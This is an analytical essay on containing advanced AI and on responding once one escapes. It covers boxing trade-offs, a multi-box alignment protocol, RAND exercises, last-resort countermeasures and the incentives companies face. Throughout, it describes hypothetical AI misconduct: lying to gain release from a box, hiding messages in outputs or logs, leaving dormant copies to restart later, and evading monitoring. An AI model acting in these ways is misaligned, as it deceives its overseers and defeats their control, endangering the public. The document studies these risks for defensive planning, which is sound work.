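Rivals may not wait while one project keeps its AI contained. Turchin points out that a well-boxed AI that cannot take over the world also cannot stop a badly boxed one from doing so, and that boxing gives an advantage to less careful projects. Each extra project also shortens the delay before the first escape. Suppose ten laboratories each have a box with a 1 per cent weekly risk of escape, and that the boxes fail independently. The average time until the first escape is then about 10 weeks, instead of 100 for a single box, and the chance that all ten hold for a year is about half a per cent.

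One good box among ten bad ones therefore gives the world very little extra time. Turchin thinks complex boxing could be useful if AI development were a single international project, like the particle physics laboratory CERN. A treaty that forced everyone to wait would have a similar effect. Other laboratories' bad boxes limit the argument for containment but don't refute it, because the leading laboratory may well be the first to have an AI that needs a box. As long as it is the only laboratory with such an AI, its box determines how long the delay lasts.

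A box could also make its owners careless. Turchin compares this to helmets, which he says lead riders to go faster and have worse accidents, though he cites no study. If boxing stops 10 per cent of escapes, as he roughly estimates, owners who increase the number of dangerous experiments by 12 per cent because they have a box are slightly worse off than they would be without one. If the box stops 90 per cent, they would have to run ten times as many to cancel the benefit.

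The objection that containment creates false confidence is serious only if the box is poor, and nobody knows whether a given laboratory's box is poor or good. Research on containment could help even if it never produced a better design, because a reliable finding that a popular type of box is nearly useless would make the laboratories using it more careful.

Turchin estimates that his full containment system could take hundreds or even thousands of people several years and billions of dollars to build, and that new forms of AI might make it obsolete immediately. He notes that the same money could be spent on other approaches to AI safety. This objection is weaker for much cheaper work, such as testing existing boxes.

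### Learning from the AI without talking to it

The most difficult objection is that the second premise requires researchers to learn something from the AI, but any contact gives it a chance to influence them. Babcock and colleagues intended their containers to let researchers study an intelligent program with some protection against leaks, social engineering and attacks from inside. In effect, they promised only "a certain level" of safety, which depends on what the researchers want to see.

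In slides for a talk, James Babcock treated the container as a tool for enforcing a policy about who may see which outputs. Information is safer when the AI controls it less directly, and an output is safer when the AI optimised it for a known purpose other than persuasion. Publishing an output is much riskier than showing it to the developers. Under the strictest policy, people ask only a few multiple-choice questions, which leaves no room in the answers for hidden messages or tricks. Ten questions with four options each give 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text.

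A twenty-bit answer from the AI may be enough to choose between research directions, but not to explain why one of them is right. Researchers could also study the AI's internal workings without asking it anything. Even this is not completely safe, since Turchin warns that a superintelligence might plan to escape through the logs people read after stopping it.

It isn't obvious that slower contact is better. Let $q$ be the number of questions per week, $r$ the risk of an escape per question, and $b$ the weekly risk that the AI escapes for some reason unrelated to the questions, such as a hardware flaw. As long as these risks are small, the average number of answers that researchers get before an escape is roughly

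$$\frac{q}{b + qr}$$

If $b = 1\%$ and $r = 1/10{,}000$, again as illustrations, a laboratory that asks 10 questions a week gets about 900 answers before the box fails, after about 91 weeks on average. At 100 questions a week, the box lasts only 50 weeks, but the laboratory gets about 5,000 answers. A laboratory that learns mainly from the AI should therefore ask quickly and then shut the AI down. Slower questioning is better if the laboratory needs the time for work elsewhere, or if a long conversation makes each further question riskier, which seems likely with a persuasive AI.

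These replies show that contact doesn't make the time worthless, because researchers can choose how much risk to take in exchange for knowledge. But they would need at least a rough idea of $b$ and $r$ to choose well. Nobody has estimated either for a superintelligence, and experiments on weaker models can only show that the true values are probably at least as high as those measured.

### An alignment plan that needs a box

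*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes confining several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, with no human contact, and letting them align themselves. They can interact only through a shared, auditable interface, where each can submit a proof that it is aligned, ask for changes to its own software or hardware, and report secret messages in what the others submit.

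The other superintelligences judge each submission without seeing one another's verdicts. A program then looks for the largest group whose members usually agree, and treats the majority view in that group as the truth. Members gain reputation when their verdicts match this view and lose it when they don't. A superintelligence leaves its box once it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

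Negozio compares this to a professor who separates students who claim to have missed an exam because of a flat tyre, and asks each of them which tyre it was. Honest students agree, and liars have to guess. In mathematical terms, suppose that two honest superintelligences make independent errors with probabilities $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability that they agree is

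$$(1-\varepsilon_i)(1-\varepsilon_j) + \varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$$

which is 82 per cent if each errs 10 per cent of the time. Negozio assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only half the time. Given enough judgements, the honest group then stands out. With ten superintelligences and these error rates, his theorem guarantees a probability of about 99 per cent or more of identifying the honest group after 200 judgements.

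The argument depends mostly on the assumption about dishonest pairs, which is hard to believe. A superintelligence could judge honestly almost every time and lie only about the proof that would free it or a useful ally. It would then agree with the honest ones far more than half the time, so the program would count it among them. Two deceivers might also agree without communicating, because the same lie benefits both. Unlike the students in the example, who have no obvious tyre to choose, a superintelligence that wants to get out has an obvious reason to accept a weak standard of proof.

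Even if the assumption were sound, the protocol would need boxes that can hold superintelligences until they align themselves. Negozio says that people must first solve the problem of boxing a superintelligence. He leaves the hardware, the buildings and the defences against radio, sound and heat signals out of scope, and lists physical containment as future work. The protocol also requires that no superintelligence start with unrestricted access to a large memory, in which it could simulate the others or build a more capable successor. He also acknowledges that at least one escape is more likely from several boxes than from one, just as it is more likely from ten laboratories than from one.

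Negozio's alignment plan cannot start without a box for a superintelligence, and nobody has published a box that meets its requirements. *Guillotine* comes closest on the hardware side, but it lets the model communicate with people, while Negozio's plan needs sealed machines that allow no human contact. Neither he nor *Guillotine*'s designers have built such a machine. Other alignment plans may not need a box, and one proposal isn't enough to tell how many do.

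## What could be done after an escape, and why is so little known about it?

Once an AI has copied itself onto computers outside the laboratory, its operators can't get it back by improving its containment. Researchers have only recently begun to write about what people could do instead. In a May 2026 paper on responding to an escape, Gruetzemacher claims that the literature deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention. He doesn't count papers, but his survey of related work supports the claim. It lists ten publications, all from 2025 or 2026, five of them from RAND.

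He divides the work into stages much like those that security teams use for ordinary computer break-ins:

1. Detection: somebody notices signs that an AI is running outside its operators' control.
2. Verification: investigators confirm this and work out what they are dealing with.
3. Containment: the authorities stop the AI from spreading and acting, although it may still exist.
4. Neutralisation: they remove the AI, including any hidden copies.
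5. Recovery: people repair the damage from both the AI and the response.

In this scheme, containment is only the emergency action after an escape, and recovery is only the repair work at the end.

### Noticing an escape

At present, employees of the company that built the AI are the most likely to notice an escape. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on the developer's own monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. A model may behave differently in tests than in use. Once a developer publishes a model openly, strangers can change and run it with little oversight.

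IST has proposed seven indicators to watch for, including scheming, deception and the manipulation of human operators. These would help most before an escape, while the developer can still read what the model writes. The developer would have no such record from a copy running on a stranger's server, so the first sign might be that someone receives an unexplained bill for computing time.

Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Suppose an engineer discovers ten copies of a model on rented servers, and the number doubles every day. If managers and officials spend a week arguing about whether this is an emergency, there will be $10 \times 2^7 = 1{,}280$ copies by the end. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware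 detection may not be enough. They want developers to agree on escalation procedures and practise them, and they call for more research on containment methods.

### Working out who is responsible

Smith and colleagues at RAND used the "Robot Insurgency" exercise to test how officials might handle the verification stage. They ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, the players acted as the committee of the National Security Council that advises the president in a crisis.

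The players first learned that a massive cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew why.

Before the players knew who had attacked, their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If they suspected China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they suspected a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They could hardly do both, so a government that guessed wrong might alienate the partner it needed most. The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences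 of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

Many players said that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world. Nobody played a version in which the government caught the agents early or had a plan ready.

The players' practical doubts are more informative, because some players knew from experience what the government could do. They thought it was poorly equipped to shut down vehicles, robots and industrial control systems, and they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first. They would have needed help from the companies that make these machines, some of which are abroad. They also wanted communications that the AI could not compromise, backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel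 to the Chinese government. They most wanted a detailed response plan, and they indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one.

In two sessions, players discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that the AI might use, but others feared that people would wreck equipment that the response depended on.

### Matching the response to the escape

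Gruetzemacher plans an active response only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly but possible. He divides these into *adversarial* cases, in which an AI deliberately works against human control, and *accidental* cases, in which people lose control without anyone intending to take over. For example, many AI systems might react to one another faster than anyone can intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it can no longer switch it off.

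Accidents and adversarial cases need different responses. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a reading leaves the safe range. An adversary would adapt to such a device, so adversarial cases need escalation, in which officials deliberately approve each harsher step and keep it in place until they are sure the AI is no longer a threat.

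He then sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt:

| Class | What the measures disrupt | Against an adversarial AI | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, AI tools that work against it | Automatic kill switches, points at which a human must approve |
| 1 | Networks, computing and robots | Cutting networks, denying the AI computing power, joint action by several countries | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
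| 2 | Power supply and production | Shutting down critical infrastructure despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

There may be little middle ground between Class 0 and the rest. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI that has spread beyond one data centre will usually have reached many more than two or three.

He suggests that the authorities should use a class of measures once the AI's damage is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. This rule seems too permissive when the measures are unreliable. Let $D$ be the damage that a successful response would prevent, $C$ the damage the response itself does, $p$ the chance that the alarm is real, and $q$ the chance that the response works. On average, the response does more good than harm only if

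$$p\,q\,D > C$$

If the alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real and the measure has a 20 per cent chance of working, $D$ must be more than ten times $C$. For Class 2, Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence that the threat is real, because such measures could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. But that confidence raises only $p$. The decision also depends on $q$, the chance that the measure works, and nobody has found out how large $q$ is for most of these measures.

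How hard an adversarial AI would be to stop depends on its abilities and on how deeply it has embedded itself in the world's infrastructure. Gruetzemacher describes four situations:

| | Not yet entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **Less capable** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but poses no serious challenge | A swarm of simple agents copying themselves across cloud servers and home devices |
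| **Highly capable** | An AI that has just escaped and still depends on computers people can identify | A power-seeking AI that has prepared for attempts to stop it |

For a superintelligence, the difference between the two lower cells matters most. People might still be able to cut the power to the machines it needs just after it escapes, but they may have no good options left once it has spread. The time between the two might be very short, so the missing thresholds that Somani and colleagues describe could determine whether any response is possible.

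Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework is a sketch. It does not cover detection or verification, and he says little about how countries would coordinate. He writes that it needs much more work before people could put it into practice. His Class 1 measures also rely on the AI needing infrastructure that the authorities can reach, but a sophisticated AI might avoid that need by spreading through consumer devices.

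### Three options of last resort

Some commentators assume that humanity could always switch off the internet or use some equally drastic measure. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for RAND, for use against an AI that had spread worldwide, or was about to, and threatened a catastrophe. He chose options that have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

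The first option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can damage electronics on the ground by causing sudden high voltages in their wiring. The pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about

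$$\frac{15{,}000{,}000\ \text{km}^2}{100{,}000\ \text{km}^2} = 150$$

of them, with pauses of unknown length in between for the atmosphere to recover.

Even then, the electromagnetic pulses might not disable the computers running the AI. A metal-sided building without windows weakens a pulse about tenfold, and Vermeer thinks that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The power grid is more exposed, so the attack could do more harm to people than to the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate. Nobody can find out for certain how well the pulses would work without setting one off.

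Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would still disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- Backbone companies could stop directing traffic between networks. The US government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
- Operators could switch off the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. This looks easier, because nine of the twelve organisations that run these servers have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a clever AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
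- Engineers could disconnect the cables and the buildings where networks meet. There are more than a thousand such buildings, besides satellites and private networks, so some connections would survive.

A successful internet shutdown would stop the AI from spreading but would not remove it. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

The last option is to send other AIs after the rogue one. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A *hunter/killer AI* would look for the rogue AI and delete it. A hunter under strict human control may be too weak to win, while one with as much freedom as its target could become a second rogue AI. But Vermeer points out that people could give the hunter entire data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to scrape together computing power from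 machines it had broken into.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. He thinks the AI tools have the best chance but calls them highly speculative. People could combine the options, starting with the AI tools because these probably need a working network to hunt down the escaped AI. An internet shutdown could follow, with nuclear explosions only if everything else had failed.

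Vermeer's analysis covers only the worst case. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and anything that requires long coordination with other countries. It therefore gives little reason to despair about an escape that somebody catches in the first hours. Vermeer concludes that more research is needed and that preventing such a crisis is all the more important. He also recommends that governments plan with partners beforehand, because this would give them options that a single country acting in a hurry does not have.

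### Removing the AI and rebuilding

The authorities might stop the AI by cutting off networks across several countries. Gruetzemacher points out that if they restore the networks before removing the AI, they will face the same problem again. In the meantime, the AI may have left dormant copies on consumer devices, set to restart once news reports suggest that people are less vigilant. A restarted copy might run slowly, but it would know how the first attempt had failed.

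Removing nearly all of the copies would not be enough. If there are 500 hidden copies and a search finds each of them with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is

$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.7\%$$

The alternatives are to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or to replace the computers and network equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks replacement would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts any government would choose it unless the incident had already come close to destroying humanity. Accidental cases may be much easier to handle, because engineers might only have to switch off whatever let the systems coordinate and then restart them in a restricted mode for checks.

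He also thinks hunter/killer AIs are better suited to this stage than to the one Vermeer had in mind. People can cut off an AI's power or network faster by disconnecting the equipment, but hunter/killer AIs might help to clear out what remains.

The repairs could be the most damaging stage. Supply chains for food and medicine depend on digital systems, so an outage of several days could disrupt them severely even if the AI had done little harm. The longer the search for hidden copies takes, the more damage the restrictions do. Gruetzemacher would also consider a recovery a failure if it restored the power supply quickly but left a small group in charge of everything.

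He expects the largest benefits from work done long before any escape. He calls this work resilience and divides it into two kinds. One would make a response possible, though still damaging, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible. Manufacturers could build robots that stop working unless a system under human control regularly renews their permission, and power stations could have physical shutdown switches that cannot be overridden through a network. The other kind makes drastic measures less harmful, for example by securing food supplies. Leaders who know their population can survive a shutdown are more likely to order one in time.

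Gruetzemacher hopes that these preparations would also deter an AI from rebelling. They might, but an AI that finds open rebellion too risky could instead wait until people depend on it more. His examples of the first kind also assume that systems secure today would withstand a superintelligence, based on the untested RAND hypothesis about reliable safeguards. The second kind does not need that assumption, because a country that can feed itself without digital networks is better off in many other disasters.

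### Plans for governments

Most of the playbook by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research is about what to do before control fails. They rate twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, then distinguish three degrees of failure. A *deviation* causes some harm and is fairly easy to stop. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to stop. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction, so no recovery plan can apply to it.

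They advise limiting where people use an AI, what it can reach and what it is allowed to do. Emergency response plans are one of six measures they recommend for keeping a vulnerable society safe over the long term, along with threat modelling, rules on acceptable uses, testing, control measures and monitoring. They say the plans should be wide-reaching and easy to put into action.

Stix and colleagues also argue that such plans would still be necessary if developers solved alignment, because a powerful AI could still malfunction, and nobody can easily guarantee in advance that it won't. This is a good argument for recovery research because it doesn't depend on pessimism about alignment.

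The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has concentrated on what the British government can do. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises the Centre's September 2025 report, which found that the government lacks the powers it needs to intervene in a crisis and that current safeguards rely heavily on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Gruetzemacher lists two further publications by the Centre from 2026. One examines gaps in how the UK governs the risk of losing control of AI, and the other analyses loss of control in terms of an AI's goals, its willingness to accept correction, and the power people have given it. However, emergency powers only determine who may give an order, and engineers would still need to know which machines to switch off.

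### Why so few people study recovery

Gruetzemacher blames the neglect on an assumption that humans cannot manage an AI once it is outside their control. His only reference for this is a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book shows that two prominent writers hold this view, but not that the view kept anyone else from studying recovery.

Definitions may have reinforced this assumption. Stix and colleagues found that several influential documents, including the 2025 International AI Safety Report, define loss of control as a situation with no clear path to regaining it. A researcher who starts from such a definition has little reason to look for a way to regain it. The 2026 edition's definition, which Gruetzemacher uses, allows for recovery at extreme cost.

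Vermeer's analysis supports the pessimists if the AI has already spread worldwide. But the first AI to escape may not be a superintelligence or quickly become one. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI escapes but considers it too dangerous to design a more capable successor, because it doesn't know how to make the successor share its goals. People would then face an opponent of about human level. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might take large risks, such as rebelling before it is ready. Both ideas are conjectures, but if either is right, recovery could be feasible in some cases even if nobody could recapture a superintelligence.

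The benefits could also be larger than those of a box. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would also be protected from one that faithfully serves a rogue state, a criminal, or a company that wants to take over. Alignment alone would not protect them from this. So even a fairly small chance of success might justify some research.

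Recovery research is also difficult for outsiders because only states can take the most drastic measures. No university can test a nuclear pulse or order a backbone company to stop traffic. Vermeer's list of requirements is good evidence of this barrier, as is the Centre's finding that even the British government lacks the necessary powers. But the barrier explains the lack of trials better than the lack of papers. Vermeer wrote his analysis without any of these powers, and a computer scientist could study how to recognise a copy of a model on a rented server without a government's help or permission.

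Some of the missing work may also be secret. Gruetzemacher notes that the public can't tell whether the US Department of Homeland Security has plans that would withstand the loss of critical infrastructure across the country. Comments by officials in the Robot Insurgency exercise suggest that in 2025 there was no plan for a rogue AI, or at least none they knew about or could mention.

The best-supported explanation is that nobody is responsible for the task. Suppose the ten copies of the model are on rented servers in three countries. The developer could recognise the copies but has no right to enter the servers. The cloud companies could switch the servers off but don't know what to look for, and each country's police can act only within its own borders. Somani and colleagues found that governments and other stakeholders have no common framework for analysing or responding to such incidents.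 Players in the RAND exercise were unsure whether the government should be able to analyse a rogue AI itself or should rely on AI companies. Gruetzemacher writes that it is unclear which organisations could manage the resilience programme he proposes.

RAND's work did not begin with a government request either. RAND researchers started both the exercise and the study of last resorts on their own initiative, with money from donors and RAND's operating income. The Washington Times (2025) reported in March that RAND had told US lawmakers to think through how to respond if an AI became an independent actor. Much of the field consists of a few people who know one another's work. Vermeer wrote or co-wrote three of the ten publications on Gruetzemacher's list, as well as the report on the exercise, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed his study.

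So no organisation is responsible for recapturing escaped AIs. This plausibly explains why research is scarce, though the evidence doesn't prove it. An agency with that responsibility would have reason to commission studies, collect data on past incidents and run exercises, as agencies responsible for floods do.

Finally, companies and officials may avoid planning for an escape because it could look like an admission that prevention will fail. A company that published instructions for recapturing its AI would be asked why it was building the AI at all. This explanation is plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a company or official refusing to plan for this reason. Operators of nuclear power stations prepare for accidents while insisting that accidents are unlikely. The law may also make such embarrassment less important. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control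 as a critical safety incident, and Stix and colleagues describe the law as saying that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report such incidents.

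## Why do AI companies have weak reasons to fund containment research?

Companies that sell AI benefit more from other kinds of safety work than from containment research. This is true even though they would be the first to need a container for a superintelligence, and already own the data centres and employ security engineers who could help design one. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy recognised part of this problem in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). They judged the measures others had proposed too burdensome for competitive AGI projects, and asked whether less burdensome ones could still reduce the risk.

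### Light, medium and heavy containment

One example is an AGI that learns to play Super Mario Brothers and whose only goal is the highest possible score. It would treat bugs as part of the game. Human players have already used bugs in a Mario game to run their own code, and an AGI might go further and exploit the computer running the game if that raised its score. It could escape onto a server without ever having a hostile goal. Developers would therefore need containers even for routine tests, which would slow down routine work.

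Babcock and colleagues classify containment by what it costs the developer:

| Category | Cost to the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Small, about as much as adopting a software library | An off-switch within easy reach |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of performance or ease of development | Monitoring that uses a good deal of extra computing |
| Heavy | A severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | Letting the AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions |

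The medium example is not theirs, but OpenAI's new monitoring is a real counterpart. It adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

In 2016 they thought developers neither needed nor would adopt anything heavier than light containment. They also thought light containment would probably not be enough for an AI that had shown it could improve itself. Earlier research had concentrated on heavy measures, and they knew of no work on which light measures were most effective. "Light" and "heavy" refer to a measure's cost, not its strength, so research could in principle make a strong heavy measure light without weakening it.

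They wanted a container that blocks unintended channels, keeps the AI away from its own logs, and shuts it down if it fails a check. Researchers should also be able to repeat any test exactly, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep simultaneous tests from communicating. No available software did all this, but they believed that engineers could build it mostly from existing techniques. They suggested several projects:

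- Write a tool that inspects a virtual machine and detects any code that is not on an approved list.
- Make existing sandboxes and virtual machines work with common machine-learning libraries, and document how to configure them securely.
- Test those libraries for flaws that an AGI could exploit, since programmers had usually written them without much thought for security.
- Put a security researcher in the AI's position and see what they can do.
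- Build debuggers that a malicious program cannot mislead or use as a way out.

None of these projects looks expensive for a large company. If ten researchers cost $1 million each per year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on them. So although the burden of heavy containment is a good explanation of why companies don't use it, it is a poor explanation of why they don't research it. The investor Jaan Tallinn and Effective Altruism Ventures funded the 2016 paper, and its acknowledgements name no AI company as a funder.

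### What confinement does to a product

Some alignment work pays for itself, because training a model to follow instructions makes it something customers will pay for. Evaluations also have commercial value, because they help a company decide whether it can release a model and defend the decision afterwards. Strict confinement would make a product less valuable. Customers buy an AI agent to visit websites, open files and use other programs on their behalf, and a strictly confined agent could not do these things.

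Containment can conflict with a model's commercial purpose during training, before the model has any customers. In 2026 OpenAI stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that many of these models are meant to power agents that browse the web and use apps, so OpenAI had to build an "offline world" of stored web pages for them to practise on. The company plans to keep the restriction only until its other safeguards justify broader access.

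Physical isolation would be more disruptive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report. The report also cites an anonymous OpenAI security engineer, who wrote that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. The engineer still considered sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

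According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, while alignment and system-wide controls become more important as a model gains broader access. This is a sensible way to sell an agent, but confinement is then strictest while the model earns nothing. Research on a stricter container would mainly help in the early stages, whereas better alignment would help for as long as the product is on sale.

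### When other people get most of the benefit

Suppose some containment research would cost a company 50 and prevent 1,000 of expected harm. (Expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 100,000 counts as 1,000.) Society would gain 950. But if the company would bear only 2 per cent of the harm, the research would save it 20, leaving it 30 worse off. Economists call the other 98 per cent an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

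Write $c$ for the cost of the research, $B$ for the expected harm it prevents, $s$ for the share of that harm the company would bear, and $v$ for whatever the research adds to the company's products. A company that considers only its own profit funds the research if

$$sB + v > c$$

The externality cannot explain on its own why containment gets less money than alignment. A misaligned AI also does most of its damage to outsiders, so $s$ is small in both cases. The difference comes from $v$. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, each kind of research costs 50 and prevents the same 1,000 of harm:

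| Research | Harm the company avoids | Added value for the business | Net result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 20 | 60 | +30 |
| Evaluations | 20 | 35 | +5 |
| Strict confinement | 20 | 0 | −30 |

If a company that cares about safety has a fixed safety budget and two projects look equally useful to the world, it will still tend to pick the one that also improves its product.

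Publication makes the problem a little worse. If one company pays for a good container design and publishes it, its competitors can use it for free, so each of them has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. If the company keeps the design secret, the design protects the world only from that company's own AI.

### A rival who gains from the delay

Suppose that using the container also delays a release, and that 100 in profit goes to a rival as a result. Society loses little, because the 100 mostly moves from one company to another. But the company's total cost rises from 50 to 150, so containment would save it money only if it bore more than 15 per cent of the harm.

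Two companies in this position can both end up worse off. Suppose each has an AI that would cause 1,000 units of expected harm if uncontained. Each company bears 4 per cent of the total harm from both AIs, because a disaster would damage the whole industry. If only one company contains its AI, it loses 100 units of profit to the other.

| | B contains its AI | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A contains its AI** | A: −50, B: −50 | A: −190, B: +60 |
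| **A does not** | A: +60, B: −190 | A: −80, B: −80 |

A and B each do better without containment, whatever the other does. So each loses 80, although each would lose 50 if a rule bound them both. If each bore 2 per cent of the harm, it would lose 40 without containment, so neither would want the rule. With these numbers, companies support a common rule but refuse to act alone when each one's share of the harm is between 2.5 and 15 per cent.

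The leading companies describe their own position in much the same way. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original version included a pledge to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It attributes the change to a "collective action problem", arguing that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

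OpenAI makes a similar case in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. It writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that shared standards should keep cautious developers from falling behind. But the first standard it proposes concerns how well people can monitor a model rather than how well a container holds it. A shared standard of this kind might do little for containment research.

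These statements are weaker evidence than they look. A company that wants to continue anyway has a reason to blame its competitors, and Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The pause also counts against the simplest version of the model, since OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of pausing without a rule that forced its rivals to pause too.

Still, competition has affected written policy. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with what it called "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one determines how much risk the others will accept.

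### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's policy includes measures for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of researchers. The company promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of alignment, and reports that outsiders review. It also recommends that the industry restrict and monitor what AI systems do inside a company. These practices are close to AI control, and some of them would help with confinement. But Anthropic does not appear to promise a container for a superintelligence, or a plan for recapturing a model that escaped.

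One of Anthropic's commitments could indirectly lead to containment research. Anthropic promises that if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A strict container could be part of that argument, but so could better alignment. Anthropic also admits that work on its safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This admission applies to safety work in general, so it supports the externality argument more than the claim that containment is at a special disadvantage.

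The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations, describes something close to a superintelligence. It divides loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A Tier 3 model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably determine whether it is evading control. One example is a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about AI that improves itself.

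OpenAI mainly responds to an unacceptable risk by not deploying the model unless it first reduces the risk enough. This works for a model that is dangerous because of what customers might do with it. But a Tier 3 model could escape while OpenAI was still testing it, so a decision not to sell it might come too late. The framework covers some internal risks from models that circumvent oversight, but it does not specify what a building or network would need to hold such a model.

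OpenAI's recovery measures include an incident response plan and teams that investigate incidents and, where necessary, "mitigate and contain" them. The teams look for the cause, fix it, and report to the authorities where the law requires this. The published description could cover anything from a faulty filter to an escaped model, and it includes no method for removing copies of a model from computers that OpenAI does not own.

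OpenAI also has an older, voluntary framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It treated a model's ability to replicate itself autonomously only as a research category, outside the main categories for which the company set formal thresholds. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This would matter for confinement because developers would have to justify their safeguards while the model was still in the laboratory.

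The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework proposed automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against deception. It left to further research what to do once a model could reason in ways people cannot monitor. It also set security levels for the company's most capable models, mainly to protect their weights from theft.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattacks. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which comes closer to confinement than the other rules do. The code's measures against insider threats include sandboxing models to reduce the risk that a model copies out its own weights. Companies that follow the code must report such a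 breach within days.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. Developers must also describe how they secure unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is broadly similar.

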